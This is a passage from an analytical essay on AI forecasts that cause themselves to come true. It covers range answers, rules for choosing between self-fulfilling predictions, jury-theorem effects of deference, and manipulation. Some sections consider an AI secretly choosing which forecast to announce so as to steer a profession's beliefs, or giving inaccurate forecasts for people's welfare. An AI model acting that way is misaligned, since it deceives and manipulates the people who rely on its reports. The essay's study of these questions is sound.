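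Bengio and colleagues want the training process itself to be neutral between futures that the initial assumptions treat as equivalent. In their example, a point moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor gives any probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability, so a predictor with a goal could use its forecasts to move the point to a chosen place. A neutral predictor that favours steps to the right at one position must equally favour steps to the left at the mirror-image position. It therefore can't steer the point towards a target on one side from every position, though it could still steer it towards the centre.

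A majority for T and a majority against it are not symmetric in this sense, because the two sides have different arguments and different numbers of supporters. This kind of neutrality therefore gives little protection. The design is also still a list of requirements and arguments rather than a working system.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes a way to break the tie without defining harm. The AI answers with a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a fixed rule determines the set. Heitzig wants to remove the AI's choice but keep its influence, because people who consult a forecaster want the answer to affect what they do.

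In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, though 80% is an unstable fixed point. If the AI doesn't answer, the chance of success is 40%. If it announces one of the three numbers, it sets her company's chance of success, and it has no basis in her question for choosing that number over the other two.

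If the only requirement is that the AI announce a set containing the chance that results from the announcement, the AI still has the same choice as before, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass. "Anything from 0% to 100%" also passes, but it gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's stricter condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Suppose the AI announces a set C, and people settle on some smaller set C′ within it and act on that. Let f(C′) be the chance that results. The answer C is strongly self-consistent if

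C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A strongly self-consistent answer is a set containing exactly the chances that its possible narrowings would produce. One of these narrowings is the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer. Every strongly self-consistent answer must therefore include the baseline, which is the chance that results when the AI gives no answer.

The AI can build the smallest such answer step by step. For the founder, it starts with the baseline of 40%. People might act on that figure, which would lead to 31%, so the AI adds 31%. They might then act on 31% alone, which would lead to 23%, or on both figures, which would lead to 27%, so the AI adds 23% and 27%. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest strongly self-consistent set exists, although reaching it may take infinitely many steps. Heitzig calls this set the least fixed point. If the forecast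 has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

In the worked version, the founder reacts to the middle of the range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls the result back towards 40%. The smallest answer consists of everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the baseline is below the boundary at 80%, which the construction never crosses.

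An "even-handed" variant starts from the baseline and all three self-fulfilling forecasts, and gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. A founder who hears that range ends up at about 41%. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision".

Scattered points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. A theorem then gives the answer directly, under two conditions:

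- The response to single numbers has no gaps and never falls as the announced number rises.
- A range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the single numbers in it.

The smallest answer then runs from the baseline to the stable fixed point whose basin contains the baseline. The founder's case fails the second condition because, by Heitzig's formula, her chance becomes 92.7% if she hears "95% to 100%", although any single figure in that range would have given at least 93.3%.

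### The range for 2050

The philosophers' steep curve meets the first condition. Suppose the philosophers also meet the second, and that the chance of a majority for T would be 30% if the AI gave no answer. The AI then reports a range from 3.5% to 30%. It would report 3.5% to 98.7% under the even-handed variant.

The first range extends to 30% only because people might disregard the answer altogether. If they act on a figure from that range, they bring about a chance between 3.5% and 23%.

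The method gives a range even when only one forecast would come true. With the gentle curve and the same baseline, the range is 30% to 64%, though the AI could have announced 64% and been right. A developer could use ranges only for questions with several self-fulfilling forecasts. But the AI would then have to recognise those questions, and a small error about the response function can make it miss one of the self-fulfilling forecasts.

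The AI's report also depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 39% it reports 3.5% to 39%, and with 41% it reports 41% to 98.7%. An error of two percentage points in the baseline, which nobody can observe directly, would nearly reverse the answer.

The baseline is ambiguous too. If 30% is only what philosophers expect today, and they keep adjusting to each other's expectations until 2050, the chance if the AI gives no answer is 3.5%. The range then shrinks to that single number.

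Heitzig shows that stopping the range at the nearest stable fixed point can fail. From a baseline of 45%, the nearest stable fixed point is 3.5%, but philosophers who start at 45% drift up to 98.7%, so a report of "3.5% to 45%" could easily turn out false.

To find any of these ranges, the AI has to predict how people would react to announcements it never makes. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the outcome of each hypothetical announcement and using a separate search to find the range. The developer can then grade the network's single-number predictions with an ordinary proper scoring rule. This would suit the design by Bengio and colleagues, with the search as part of the scaffold. But the network can learn only from the outcomes of announcements the AI actually makes, which Heitzig lists as an open problem.

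### How readers might take a range

Heitzig assumes, rather than measures, how people react to a range. The simplest guess is that they take the middle. The middle of 3.5% to 30% is about 17%, and if people react to that figure, the chance becomes 9%, which is inside the range.

The middle of the even-handed range is 51%, which leads to a chance of 62%. That is also inside the range, so the AI would not have been wrong. But the range, like a forecast of 50%, would move philosophers who started at 30% into the high basin, even though it nominally favours no fixed point.

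Readers may also hear only part of the range. If newspapers reported that an AI gives T "up to a 98.7% chance", and philosophers reacted to that number, it would come true. The lower end would come true if they reported that instead. Strong self-consistency protects the AI from being wrong, but it leaves the outcome to whoever summarizes its answer, and some of those people will favor one side of the dispute.

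The narrower range avoids this problem because both ends lead to the same consensus. It also lies entirely below 50%, so most readers would take it as a forecast that T will lose. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that people respond to whether an option is ahead as well as to the size of its lead. If philosophers do the same, announcing "3.5% to 30%" will have much the same effect as announcing 3.5%.

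Some readers might rebel, which would violate the second condition. If T's supporters thought the range meant the AI had little idea, and campaigned harder, the chance could rise above 30% and make the answer false.

### Whether the choice has only moved

One objection to all these designs is that somebody still chooses. The developer decides whether the AI reports the smallest range or the even-handed one, which stand-in replaces its forecast, or what counts as harm. Whoever words the question also has influence. Under Heitzig's rule, a user can ask for the chance that T wins a majority or the chance that it doesn't, and the second answer mirrors the first. But if a user asks about philosophers who accept *or lean towards* T, instead of only those who accept it, a majority is easier to reach, and the toss-up level might fall from 0.45 to 0.36. The low fixed point would then disappear, and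 the smallest range would run from 30% to 99.4%, even with the baseline still at 30%. A user who wanted a favourable answer could try several wordings.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the designs pointless. A developer who adopts one rule for all questions, before anyone has asked about T, can't have picked it for its effect on T. Outsiders can also read a published rule and argue against it, which they can't do with a preference that training has left somewhere inside a network. The baseline is also partly a matter of fact. Researchers could survey what philosophers expect, and if a developer misstated the result, others could point out the error.

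These advantages weaken once the developer knows what the rule will do. If a company works out that its rule leads philosophers towards rejecting T, and then keeps the rule, it is in the same position as the programmer who learns what starting the search at 0.50 does.

The smallest-range rule is also biased on every question. When its conditions hold, it never moves a community out of the basin that contains the community's baseline. Anyone who adopts the rule accepts that communities should end up where they were already heading, even if some were heading towards a mistake.

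## What should guide the choice

Other selection rules prioritize something other than where a community is already heading, such as the truth of T, people's welfare or the ease of changing course later. On the steep curve, the AI can announce 3.5%, 40% or 98.7% and be right. If it stayed silent, philosophers who now expect a 30% chance would drift to 3.5%.

### Rules that use only the response function

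An AI that looks for the most predictable future announces 98.7%, and it can do this without an opinion about T. Predictability has some value, since a department that hires for the long term can plan around a near-certain majority, but it wouldn't bring philosophers closer to the truth. No one could detect this rule from the AI's record, either. Perdomo points out that when a forecaster passes every calibration test, the data look as if the forecaster had no influence and was simply very good at predicting.

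The AI could instead interfere as little as possible by announcing the figure that present expectations lead to, which is 3.5%. It would then bring about nothing that wasn't going to happen anyway. But present expectations may not be people's own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this point about preferences, which people partly construct while dealing with AI systems, so a snapshot of them can misrepresent longer-term commitments. If philosophers expect 30% because last year's chatbots told them so, an AI that defers to their expectations is deferring to those chatbots. This rule also differs from announcing the self-fulfilling forecast closest to what people expect, which for an expectation of 30% would be the fragile 40%.

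An AI that knew nothing about present expectations might choose the stable forecast with the larger basin. The high basin covers 60% of the range, so if every starting point were equally likely, philosophers would more often end up at 98.7%. That makes 98.7% a sensible guess for a community whose starting point is unknown. But if a community is known to start at 30%, the size of the high basin is irrelevant. Measuring basins by their share of the percentage range is also arbitrary, since both are infinitely wide on a log-odds scale.

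Dean Foster and Peyton Young developed a rule for the very long run, called stochastic stability. It assumes that random shocks keep disturbing a community. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the community spends there doesn't fall to zero as the shocks become vanishingly small. Philosophers' expectations have to rise by 36 points to leave the low consensus and fall by 59 to leave the high one. If shocks are equally likely in both directions, the community will spend nearly all of the very long run at the high consensus of 98.7%. Unlike the other rules, this one allows for chance, but the very long run could be centuries and the survey is in 2050.

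Predictability, basin size and stochastic stability all favour 98.7%, but their agreement gives a developer no extra reason to choose it, because all three favour it only because the toss-up level, 0.45, is below one half. If the level were 0.55, all three would favour T's defeat.

### Focal points and payoffs

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. He called such a solution a focal point. Focal points are a good guide when people want to coordinate and have no other basis for choosing, but they help the AI little, because whatever it announces becomes conspicuous. Which prediction stands out beforehand, if any, depends on how one describes the choice. The status quo, in which T has no majority, points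 to 3.5%. The most conspicuous number is 50%, but that prediction isn't self-fulfilling, and announcing it would move philosophers towards 98.7%.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two other rules in 1988, both of which require knowing the payoffs. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it is better for everyone than the other equilibria. It is risk dominant if, roughly, it is the safer choice for people who are unsure what others will do. In *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (1991), Carlsson and van Damme study these rules in games where each player has a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one that pays more as more players choose it.

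Choosing a research topic can be such a game. Suppose a project that builds on T is worth 10 to a philosopher, multiplied by the fraction of her colleagues who also build on T, while an unrelated project is worth 6 whatever they do. If everyone builds on T, everyone gets 10 instead of 6, so that equilibrium is payoff dominant. But if she regards every possible fraction as equally likely, building on T is worth only 5 on average, so the unrelated project is risk dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later put risk dominance first in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*.

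It's much harder to assign a payoff to *accepting* T. A philosopher who wants only to be right gains nothing when others agree with her, because her payoff depends on whether T is true. One who wants only to agree with the majority does equally well under either consensus, so neither is payoff dominant. The two rules could therefore guide a choice about what philosophers work on, but they may not apply to what philosophers believe. They don't reliably describe behaviour either. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff and risk dominant, yet only half of the participants chose the corresponding strategy.

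### The circle in choosing the truest consensus

Most people who ask what philosophers will conclude about T presumably also want to know whether T is true. This suggests that the AI should bring about the consensus it thinks is closest to the truth. If it thinks T is more likely true than false, it announces 98.7%, and otherwise 3.5%.

Under this rule, a slight leaning has a very large effect. Suppose the AI is 60% confident that T is true. If it announces 98.7%, the community has a 60% chance of ending up right, compared with 41% if it announces 3.5%, so the rule recommends 98.7%. A majority for T is then almost certain to form because of a judgement only a little better than a coin toss, and later readers will treat that majority as much stronger evidence than the judgement that produced it.

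The rule is also circular. The philosophers of 2050 were supposed to supply the answer key that philosophy lacks, but the AI must judge whether T is true before it can choose the truest consensus. If its judgement is good enough to settle what a profession believes, the developer could have asked it directly whether T is true, and why. If it isn't, the AI can't apply the rule well. In both cases the forecast adds only a survey result that will seem to confirm the AI's opinion about T.

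One way to avoid the circularity is to find another reason to trust the AI's judgement. Carl Shulman's plan to test systems on checkable questions first would provide one if skill on those questions carries over to philosophy. But then the tests would justify the trust, and the AI could give its opinion and arguments openly, without presenting them as a prediction.

Asking several AI systems helps less than it seems to, because systems trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, all 14 are wrong on about 1.5% of questions.

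The AI could also rely on philosophers' judgement instead of its own. If it gave a neutral forecast of 50%, the chance of a majority for T would be 60%, which suggests that philosophers lean slightly towards T when nobody pushes them. This is some evidence for T if philosophers tend to be right, though it may only show that T's supporters are easier to encourage. The weight this leaning deserves depends on how many people reached it independently.

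### How following a forecast weakens the evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority is more reliable than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With 25 philosophers who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time.

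Now suppose each of the 25 follows the AI's forecast half the time and otherwise judges alone. The result depends on how often the forecast favours the correct side.

| How often the forecast favours the right side | One philosopher is right | The majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 60% | 85% |
| 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% |

The majority now almost always sides with the forecast, so it is only about as reliable as the forecast. The forecast makes the majority more reliable only if it favours the right side more than 84% of the time. A forecast chosen for its predictability has nothing to do with whether T is true, so it belongs in the 50% row, where the majority is right barely more often than a coin flip would be.

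In the 80% row, each philosopher does better by listening to the forecast, but the group does worse. List and Pettit (2003) explain in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* that someone who defers to a more reliable source is more likely to be right, but her vote adds no evidence once we know the source's answer. They also note that judging for oneself takes time and effort, so people who expect others to do it may not bother. A confident forecast about T would give philosophers another reason to leave that work to others.

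Even a little deference can make the majority of a large group unreliable. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies voters who follow an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise use their own judgment. If voters are right 60% of the time on their own, the majority of a large group is no longer guaranteed to be right once they follow the leader more than one time in six, because the majority will then be wrong whenever the leader is. If the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the chance of following. At one in six, the correlation is only 0.03, which researchers could easily miss in a survey.

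Deference also changes what a survey result is worth as evidence. Suppose 20 of the 25 philosophers accept T and 5 reject it. If they judged independently and T began at even odds, List and Pettit's formula gives the probability that T is true as

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

where p is each philosopher's reliability and m is the margin. With p = 0.6 and m = 15, this is 99.8%. Now suppose the AI had forecast a majority for T, for reasons unrelated to its truth, and the philosophers followed it half the time. Each would then accept T with a probability of 80% if T is true and 70% if it is false. The same 20 to 5 result now gives T a probability of only 66%. The five dissenters must have judged for themselves, so each of them counts for as much as about three of the philosophers who agreed with the forecast.

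Real philosophers' judgments are not independent even before an AI makes a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and methods, and that these common causes usually make their mistakes coincide. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independence, and which one applies depends on how people interact and what they have all seen. The figures of 85% and 99.8% are therefore too high for any real profession, and a forecast would do less damage than in the example. But a widely used AI reaches nearly everyone at once, which few textbooks or charismatic teachers do.

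Deference is harmless if people form their independent judgements first. List and Pettit describe a group whose members honestly reveal their private judgements and then all adopt the majority view. The group ends up unanimous and exactly as reliable as the original majority, though an outsider can no longer tell whether that majority was narrow. A developer could imitate this by collecting philosophers' sealed opinions of T before publishing anything. That would preserve today's judgements but not the ones philosophers would have formed between now and 2050, which were the reason for asking about 2050.

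The argument counts against both announcements, but more heavily against 98.7%, because philosophers who expect T to lose would have to defer more to the AI to reach that figure.

### What people would conclude on reflection

To avoid judging T, the AI might work out what philosophers would conclude if they reasoned well and never saw a forecast. It would then announce the self-fulfilling forecast closest to that conclusion. Unlike a counterfactual forecast, which removes only the AI's influence, this rule also removes the influence of haste, fashion and career worries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a similar idea for people's wishes, in which an AI models people as imperfect reasoners and infers what they would come to want if they thought harder. The rule is attractive because understanding philosophers is closer to what a forecaster is good at than judging T is,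 and because the conclusion would still be the philosophers' own.

Part of the circularity returns, however, because somebody has to decide what counts as reasoning well. A dispute about time may depend on how much weight to give intuition and how much to give simplicity, and anyone who settles that has done much to settle T. Good reasoning may also not lead to a single conclusion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that people's informed preferences can still change through drift, choice or transformation. Similarly, two groups of careful philosophers might reach different conclusions if they met the same arguments in a different order.

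Even a clear answer might not match any forecast the AI can honestly give. Suppose that, after good reasoning, there would be a 70% chance of a majority for T. The closest self-fulfilling forecast is 98.7%, so a rule meant to respect a moderate leaning would turn it into a near-certainty.

The AI could also choose the result people would approve of, but their approval may depend on what the AI does to them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the AI shows him is worth −100 to him, but it makes him a believer, and each one after that is worth +100. If the AI adds up his satisfaction at each moment, the total is positive by the third theory. Judged by Bob's original preferences, the AI shouldn't have shown him any, even though his later preferences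 favor showing him more indefinitely.

The philosophers of 2050 may be in Bob's position. If T wins, most of them will be glad that the AI announced it, and if T loses, most will be glad that it didn't. So we can't use their approval to decide whether the AI should announce T. Going by the views of today's philosophers would avoid this problem, but it would entrench whatever they happen to think now.

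Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards of this kind. One that they propose themselves allows an AI to influence people only if every version of those people, changed or unchanged, would judge the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. T's supporters and opponents are unlikely to agree on either announcement, so the AI would stay silent, which leads to 3.5%. The researchers found that each of the eight standards either encourages influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

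### What would be best for people

Antill thinks people should hold whichever self-fulfilling belief would be best if true. This suggests that the AI should announce the consensus that would do people the most good.

The rule works best where people want the same thing. In the common-project game by Góis and colleagues, an AI optimized only for accuracy has no reason to prefer success to failure, and it should clearly break that tie in favour of success. The researchers acknowledge that judging forecasts by their consequences brings in moral values, such as how to weigh individual freedom against public health, but they argue that considering only accuracy isn't neutral either, since it can leave everyone worse off.

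They also show that the rule can conflict with honesty. In some of their networks, no accurate forecast leads every group to succeed. An AI that maximised welfare there would have to make inaccurate forecasts, and people would trust it less as they noticed. So an AI can use welfare to choose between accurate forecasts without much difficulty, but if it pursued welfare without limiting itself to accurate forecasts, it would sometimes mislead people for their own good.

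It may not matter which consensus the AI brings about among the philosophers, because hardly anyone's life depends on whether most of them think that time passes. Other questions matter more, but for many of them the best consensus depends on the right answer. Suppose philosophers disagreed about whether fish feel pain. A consensus that they do could prevent a great deal of suffering if it were true, but would impose costs on fishermen for no benefit if it were false. To know which consensus would be better, the AI would have to know whether fish feel pain, which is the question it was using the consensus to answer.

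### The consensus that is easiest to revise

If the AI can't tell which consensus is right, it might choose the one that philosophers could most easily abandon later. This could help avoid lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues define as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. A community that can still change its mind can recover from the AI's mistake.

We can measure this with the response function. To remove the low consensus (3.5%), new arguments for T would have to lower the toss-up level by about 0.08, from 0.45 to 0.37. To remove the high one (98.7%), arguments against T would have to raise it by about 0.18, to 0.63. The rule therefore favours the low consensus, since less than half as large a shift would let philosophers leave it. Stochastic stability favours the high consensus because it is harder to leave.

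Under this rule, the AI always ends up promoting the side that philosophers are less inclined towards on their own, because that consensus is easier to leave. If philosophers' leanings are any evidence of what is true, that side is also less likely to be right. And if arguments can easily dislodge a consensus, perhaps a lobby group or another company's AI can too.

How much ease of revision is worth depends on how confident the AI is. Suppose it thinks T is 60% likely to be true. Suppose also that a mistaken low consensus has a 50% chance of being corrected within a few decades after 2050, that a mistaken high one has only a 10% chance, and that philosophers never abandon a correct one. Treating each forecast as certain to come true, the chance that philosophers end up right is

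- after announcing the low forecast: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70
- after announcing the high forecast: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

So an AI that thinks T is probably true can still have good reason to announce that T will lose, even if it only wants philosophers to be right eventually. With these invented figures, it would prefer 98.7% only if it were more than about 64% confident in T. The calculation ignores any harm a mistake does before someone corrects it.

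### Drawing lots and voting

A developer who distrusts every reason for preferring one consensus could choose one at random. A lottery can't favour the company's own opinions. If developers drew lots on many questions and kept a record, researchers could also compare the outcomes later and measure how strongly the forecasts had influenced people.

Somebody still has to set the lottery's odds. Equal odds for 3.5% and 98.7% would raise the overall chance of a majority for T to 51%, well above the 30% that philosophers expect. To keep it at 30%, the lottery would have to select 98.7% about 28% of the time. A lottery also makes no use of whatever the AI does know. If one consensus would clearly be worse, a 28% chance of it is too high.

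An open lottery might also prevent the forecast it selects from coming true. Philosophers who knew that the forecast had been chosen at random would learn nothing about T from it, and those who follow the AI because they respect its judgement would stop. Others might still conform if they expected their colleagues to. But if the coefficient of the response function fell from 8 to 3, the only forecast that could come true would be 64%, and whichever number the lottery selected would be wrong. Keeping the lottery secret would preserve the reaction, but only because philosophers would mistake a random choice for the AI's judgement.

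The developer could instead let philosophers vote on which forecast to publish. This would at least involve the people whose opinions it would affect. But most supporters of T would presumably vote for 98.7% and most opponents for 3.5%, so the vote would be little more than a poll on T. Since philosophers now expect T to fall short, the low forecast would probably win. Publishing the count would also influence opinion before the AI had announced anything. These problems would be smaller if people voted on a rule for selecting forecasts on all questions before they knew which forecast it would select for T.

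### If there is no fact to find

The arguments about truth and evidence assume that T is true or false regardless of what philosophers think. This realist view is natural for a question about time. It is more controversial in ethics, where some philosophers hold that there are no moral facts, or that people in some way construct them.

On the most extreme version, the right answer to a moral question is whatever people end up agreeing on. The AI's announcement would then create the right answer along with the consensus. The AI couldn't choose the truest consensus, because any of them would be true once it formed. A consensus that formed because people deferred to the AI would be no worse as evidence, because there would be no separate right answer for it to be evidence of.

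Few people who reject realism need to go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems don't require realism. A standard that a society has constructed will do, as long as it exists before the decision and doesn't depend on how the group decides. Suppose a moral view is correct if it follows from values people already hold. The AI could still be wrong about what follows, and a crowd that deferred to it would be weaker evidence than a crowd that didn't. So whether someone is a realist matters less to the choice of forecast than whether their standard of correctness exists before the forecast does.

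Even without any such standard, the choice isn't arbitrary. Qiu and colleagues observe that a population can still converge on harmful beliefs where there is no objective truth, citing slavery and racism as examples. People who think there are no moral facts can still care about that harm and whether anyone could undo it. Rejecting realism may therefore remove the truth rule, but it makes welfare and ease of revision more important.

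### When the rules disagree

For the 2050 case, the rules give these results:

| Selection rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Most predictable outcome | 98.7% |
| Larger basin | 98.7% |
| Stochastic stability | 98.7% |
| Present expectation | 3.5% |
| Easiest to revise | 3.5% |
| Only what everyone prefers to silence | None, and silence leads to 3.5% |
| Vote among today's philosophers | Probably 3.5% |
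| Nearest the truth | 98.7% if the AI thinks T more likely true than false, otherwise 3.5% |
| Good reasoning without a forecast | Depends on where the reasoning would lead |
| Focal point | Depends on what stands out |
| Payoff or risk dominance | None without payoffs |
| Welfare | None for a question about time |
| Lottery | Either |

A developer has to choose without knowing which rule is right. Suppose she gives 40% credence to the truth rule, 35% to present expectation and 25% to ease of revision, and the AI is 60% confident in T. If she follows the rule she finds most credible, the AI announces 98.7%. If she adds up the credence behind each forecast, the AI announces 3.5%, which has 60% of her credence behind it against 40% for 98.7%. Both methods ignore how much is at stake under each rule. If the AI became 95% confident in T, neither result would change, although the case for 98.7%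 would be far stronger.

To take that into account, she would need a common scale for weighing it against truth. She can compare truth and ease of revision by how much each would help philosophers eventually be right, as in the calculation with 70% and 64%. But she has no similar way to decide how large a gain in truth would justify overriding what people now expect.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists for an AI that changes people, but they are cautiously optimistic. People without a theory of whose preferences count still help one another in ways that most of them find acceptable. A developer could likewise look for an option that is acceptable under most of the rules. She could collect sealed opinions before publishing anything, have the AI openly give its reasons for and against T, or let it answer with a range instead of a number.

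If the AI must announce one number, and neither it nor the developer is confident about T or the right rule, the best default seems to be the consensus that is easier to revise, because philosophers could later correct a mistake about either. This default should not apply where one outcome is plainly worse for everyone, as in the common project, or where the AI has shown on checkable questions that its judgement deserves more trust.

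The default is also easier to accept here because philosophers were already heading for 3.5%. If they had started out expecting a 50% chance, they would have drifted to 98.7% without the AI. The low consensus would still have been the easier one to revise, but few people would call it cautious for the AI to reverse the whole community's drift to get there.

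## When choosing the forecast is manipulation

A developer could settle on the better consensus and still wrong philosophers by the way she brings it about. Suppose again that they expect a 30% chance of a majority for T, and that the AI prefers the future in which T wins. It could act on this preference, or set it aside, in four ways:

- Secret choice: it announces 98.7% and explains nothing.
- Open choice: it announces a high figure, adds that a low one would also have come true, and gives its reasons for preferring the high one.
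- Full list: it publishes 3.5%, 40% and 98.7% and recommends none of them.
- Authorised rule: it announces whatever a selection rule produces, and a body entitled to act for philosophers adopted that rule in advance.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually describe manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but they have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their proposals into several families. On one account, manipulators bypass a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. A related account equates manipulation with hidden influence. Other philosophers treat it as trickery, which means getting someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. Still others treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion,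 such as nagging. What follows applies these accounts to the 2050 forecast.

| Is it manipulation? | Secret choice | Open choice | Full list | Authorised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | Only if readers don't know the rule |
| Trickery | Yes | No | No | Only if readers don't know the rule |
| Pressure | Possibly | Possibly | Hardly | Possibly |

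On this strict account, nothing in the top row counts as manipulation, because philosophers who hear a forecast can still think about it. But guilt trips don't count either. Massimo Renzo proposes an easier condition to meet: manipulators deliberately interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. A secret choice of forecast can meet this condition even if T is true. A philosopher might accept T because she thinks the AI foresaw how the arguments would turn out, when it picked one of two possible outcomes.

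Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define hidden influence as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Readers of the forecast know that the AI made it, and many know that forecasts affect people. But they don't know that an opposite forecast would also have come true, and they could hardly find out without knowing the response function.

Accounts of manipulation that require an intention to mislead may not fit an AI. If it announced 98.7% only because predictable outcomes earn the best score, it need not have wanted anybody to believe anything about T. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators can be merely negligent, influencing people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to those people. His account therefore covers a forecaster that pursues only its score.

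Being open about how it chose the forecast helps the AI least against the charge that it is pressuring people. The encyclopedia counts convincing someone that her friends will scorn her choice as an example of manipulation. A forecast of a near-certain majority for T warns a philosopher looking for work that most of her future colleagues will disagree with her if she rejects it. She may worry about this even if she knows that the AI selected the majority. A weather forecaster who predicts rain doesn't pressure picnickers, because the rain would have come anyway, but the AI helps to create the majority she fears. Joel Rudinow would count pressure as manipulative only if it targets a weakness that the manipulator thinks will make the person unable to resist. One number published for everyone probably doesn't meet this condition, though personal messages to anxious job applicants might.

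Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation covers every case, and treats it as a matter of degree. In his view, a lack of transparency and a departure from what people expect are among the features that make an act more manipulative. Secretly choosing a forecast has both features, since people who ask for a forecast expect the AI to report an outcome rather than choose one.

### How a true forecast can deceive

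People normally take a forecast as a report of something that will happen whatever the forecaster says. A reader who sees "98.7%" will tend to assume that T would also have won if the AI had stayed silent or announced a different figure. On the steep curve, both assumptions are false. If the AI secretly chooses 3.5% instead, readers are right to assume that silence would have led to the same result, because philosophers were already heading there, but wrong to assume that any other announcement would have. A secret low forecast is therefore less deceptive than a secret high one, but still not fully honest.

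The forecast's value as evidence depends on how the AI chose it. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in T and thinks an honest observer would be twice as likely to foresee a majority for T if T were true than if it were false. If she treats the AI as an honest observer, its forecast should raise her confidence to 67%. But if the AI would have chosen 98.7% whether or not T was true, she should have stayed at 50%. The AI has then moved her by 17 percentage points without making a false statement.

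King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace such errors to what they call a process mistake, which is treating something as independent of one's own activity when it isn't. A forecaster can lure other people into this mistake. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable gains, when they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later the chosen pupils had gained more in IQ than the others, so the prediction came true, but not for the reason the teachers believed. Later reviewers warned against overstating the effect.

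Checking the forecast against the result won't expose the mistake. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who use software to predict where crime will occur, but a bug has made its predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places. Her officers record more crime there, so the predictions seem accurate. The other captain only changes which officers patrol those places. She sees the predictions fail and starts looking for the fault. Philosophers would be like the captain who sent extra patrols, since the 2050 survey would match whichever of the two forecasts they had heard.

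A forecast can mislead people without anyone deceiving them, for instance when the AI doesn't know that it had a choice of forecasts. A company that knew about the alternatives and kept quiet could not claim ignorance.

### Whether disclosure helps

The AI could avoid deceiving readers by explaining how it chose its forecast. But King and Mertens argue that people can bring about a self-fulfilling prophecy on purpose only while others don't know what they are doing. Once everyone knows that the announcement is just a means to produce the outcome, "prediction is no longer the right concept".

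This is less convincing where people have other reasons to do what they expect others to do. For example, depositors who know that only a run could bring down their bank still have reason to withdraw their money before others do. King and Mertens set aside examples from economics and finance, where people already allow for such effects. Disclosure would probably weaken philosophers' reaction without removing it, as an open lottery would.

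If disclosure reduced the coefficient of the response function from 8 to 6, there would still be two stable fixed points, at about 12% and 95%. The AI could openly choose between them, but it would have to announce the new figures, because a forecast of 98.7% would now lead to 96%. If the coefficient fell below about 5.5, the low fixed point would disappear, leaving the AI only one correct forecast. If it fell to 3, both original forecasts would be wrong.

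Alan Strudler holds that changing someone's behaviour is manipulative if the method works only because the person is unaware of it. An AI could use this as a test and refuse to announce any figure that would stop being correct if readers knew how the AI had chosen it. Both original forecasts fail this test with a coefficient of 3, and the revised figures of 12% and 95% pass it with a coefficient of 6.

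A forecast can pass this test and still put pressure on people. It can also pass simply because readers ignore the explanation, and many will never see it. Van Basshuysen points out in *Performative Power in Science* that a prediction spreads through copies, such as a news story or a remark to a friend. "98.7%" is much easier to repeat than an account of fixed points, so an explanation on the company's website might reach few of the people who see the number.

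The full list gives readers the most information, but it is also a new announcement. If readers averaged the three figures, they would get 47%. The chance of a majority would then be 55%, and further reactions would raise it to the high consensus. If they ignored the list, they would drift to the low consensus. The list also gives campaigners for T a target by showing that the boundary is near 40%.

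*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) describes a similar problem with conditional forecasts. An economist might correctly state that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. But repeating the statement can help make it false, because customers who keep hearing it may become so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run.

### The argument that no option is neutral

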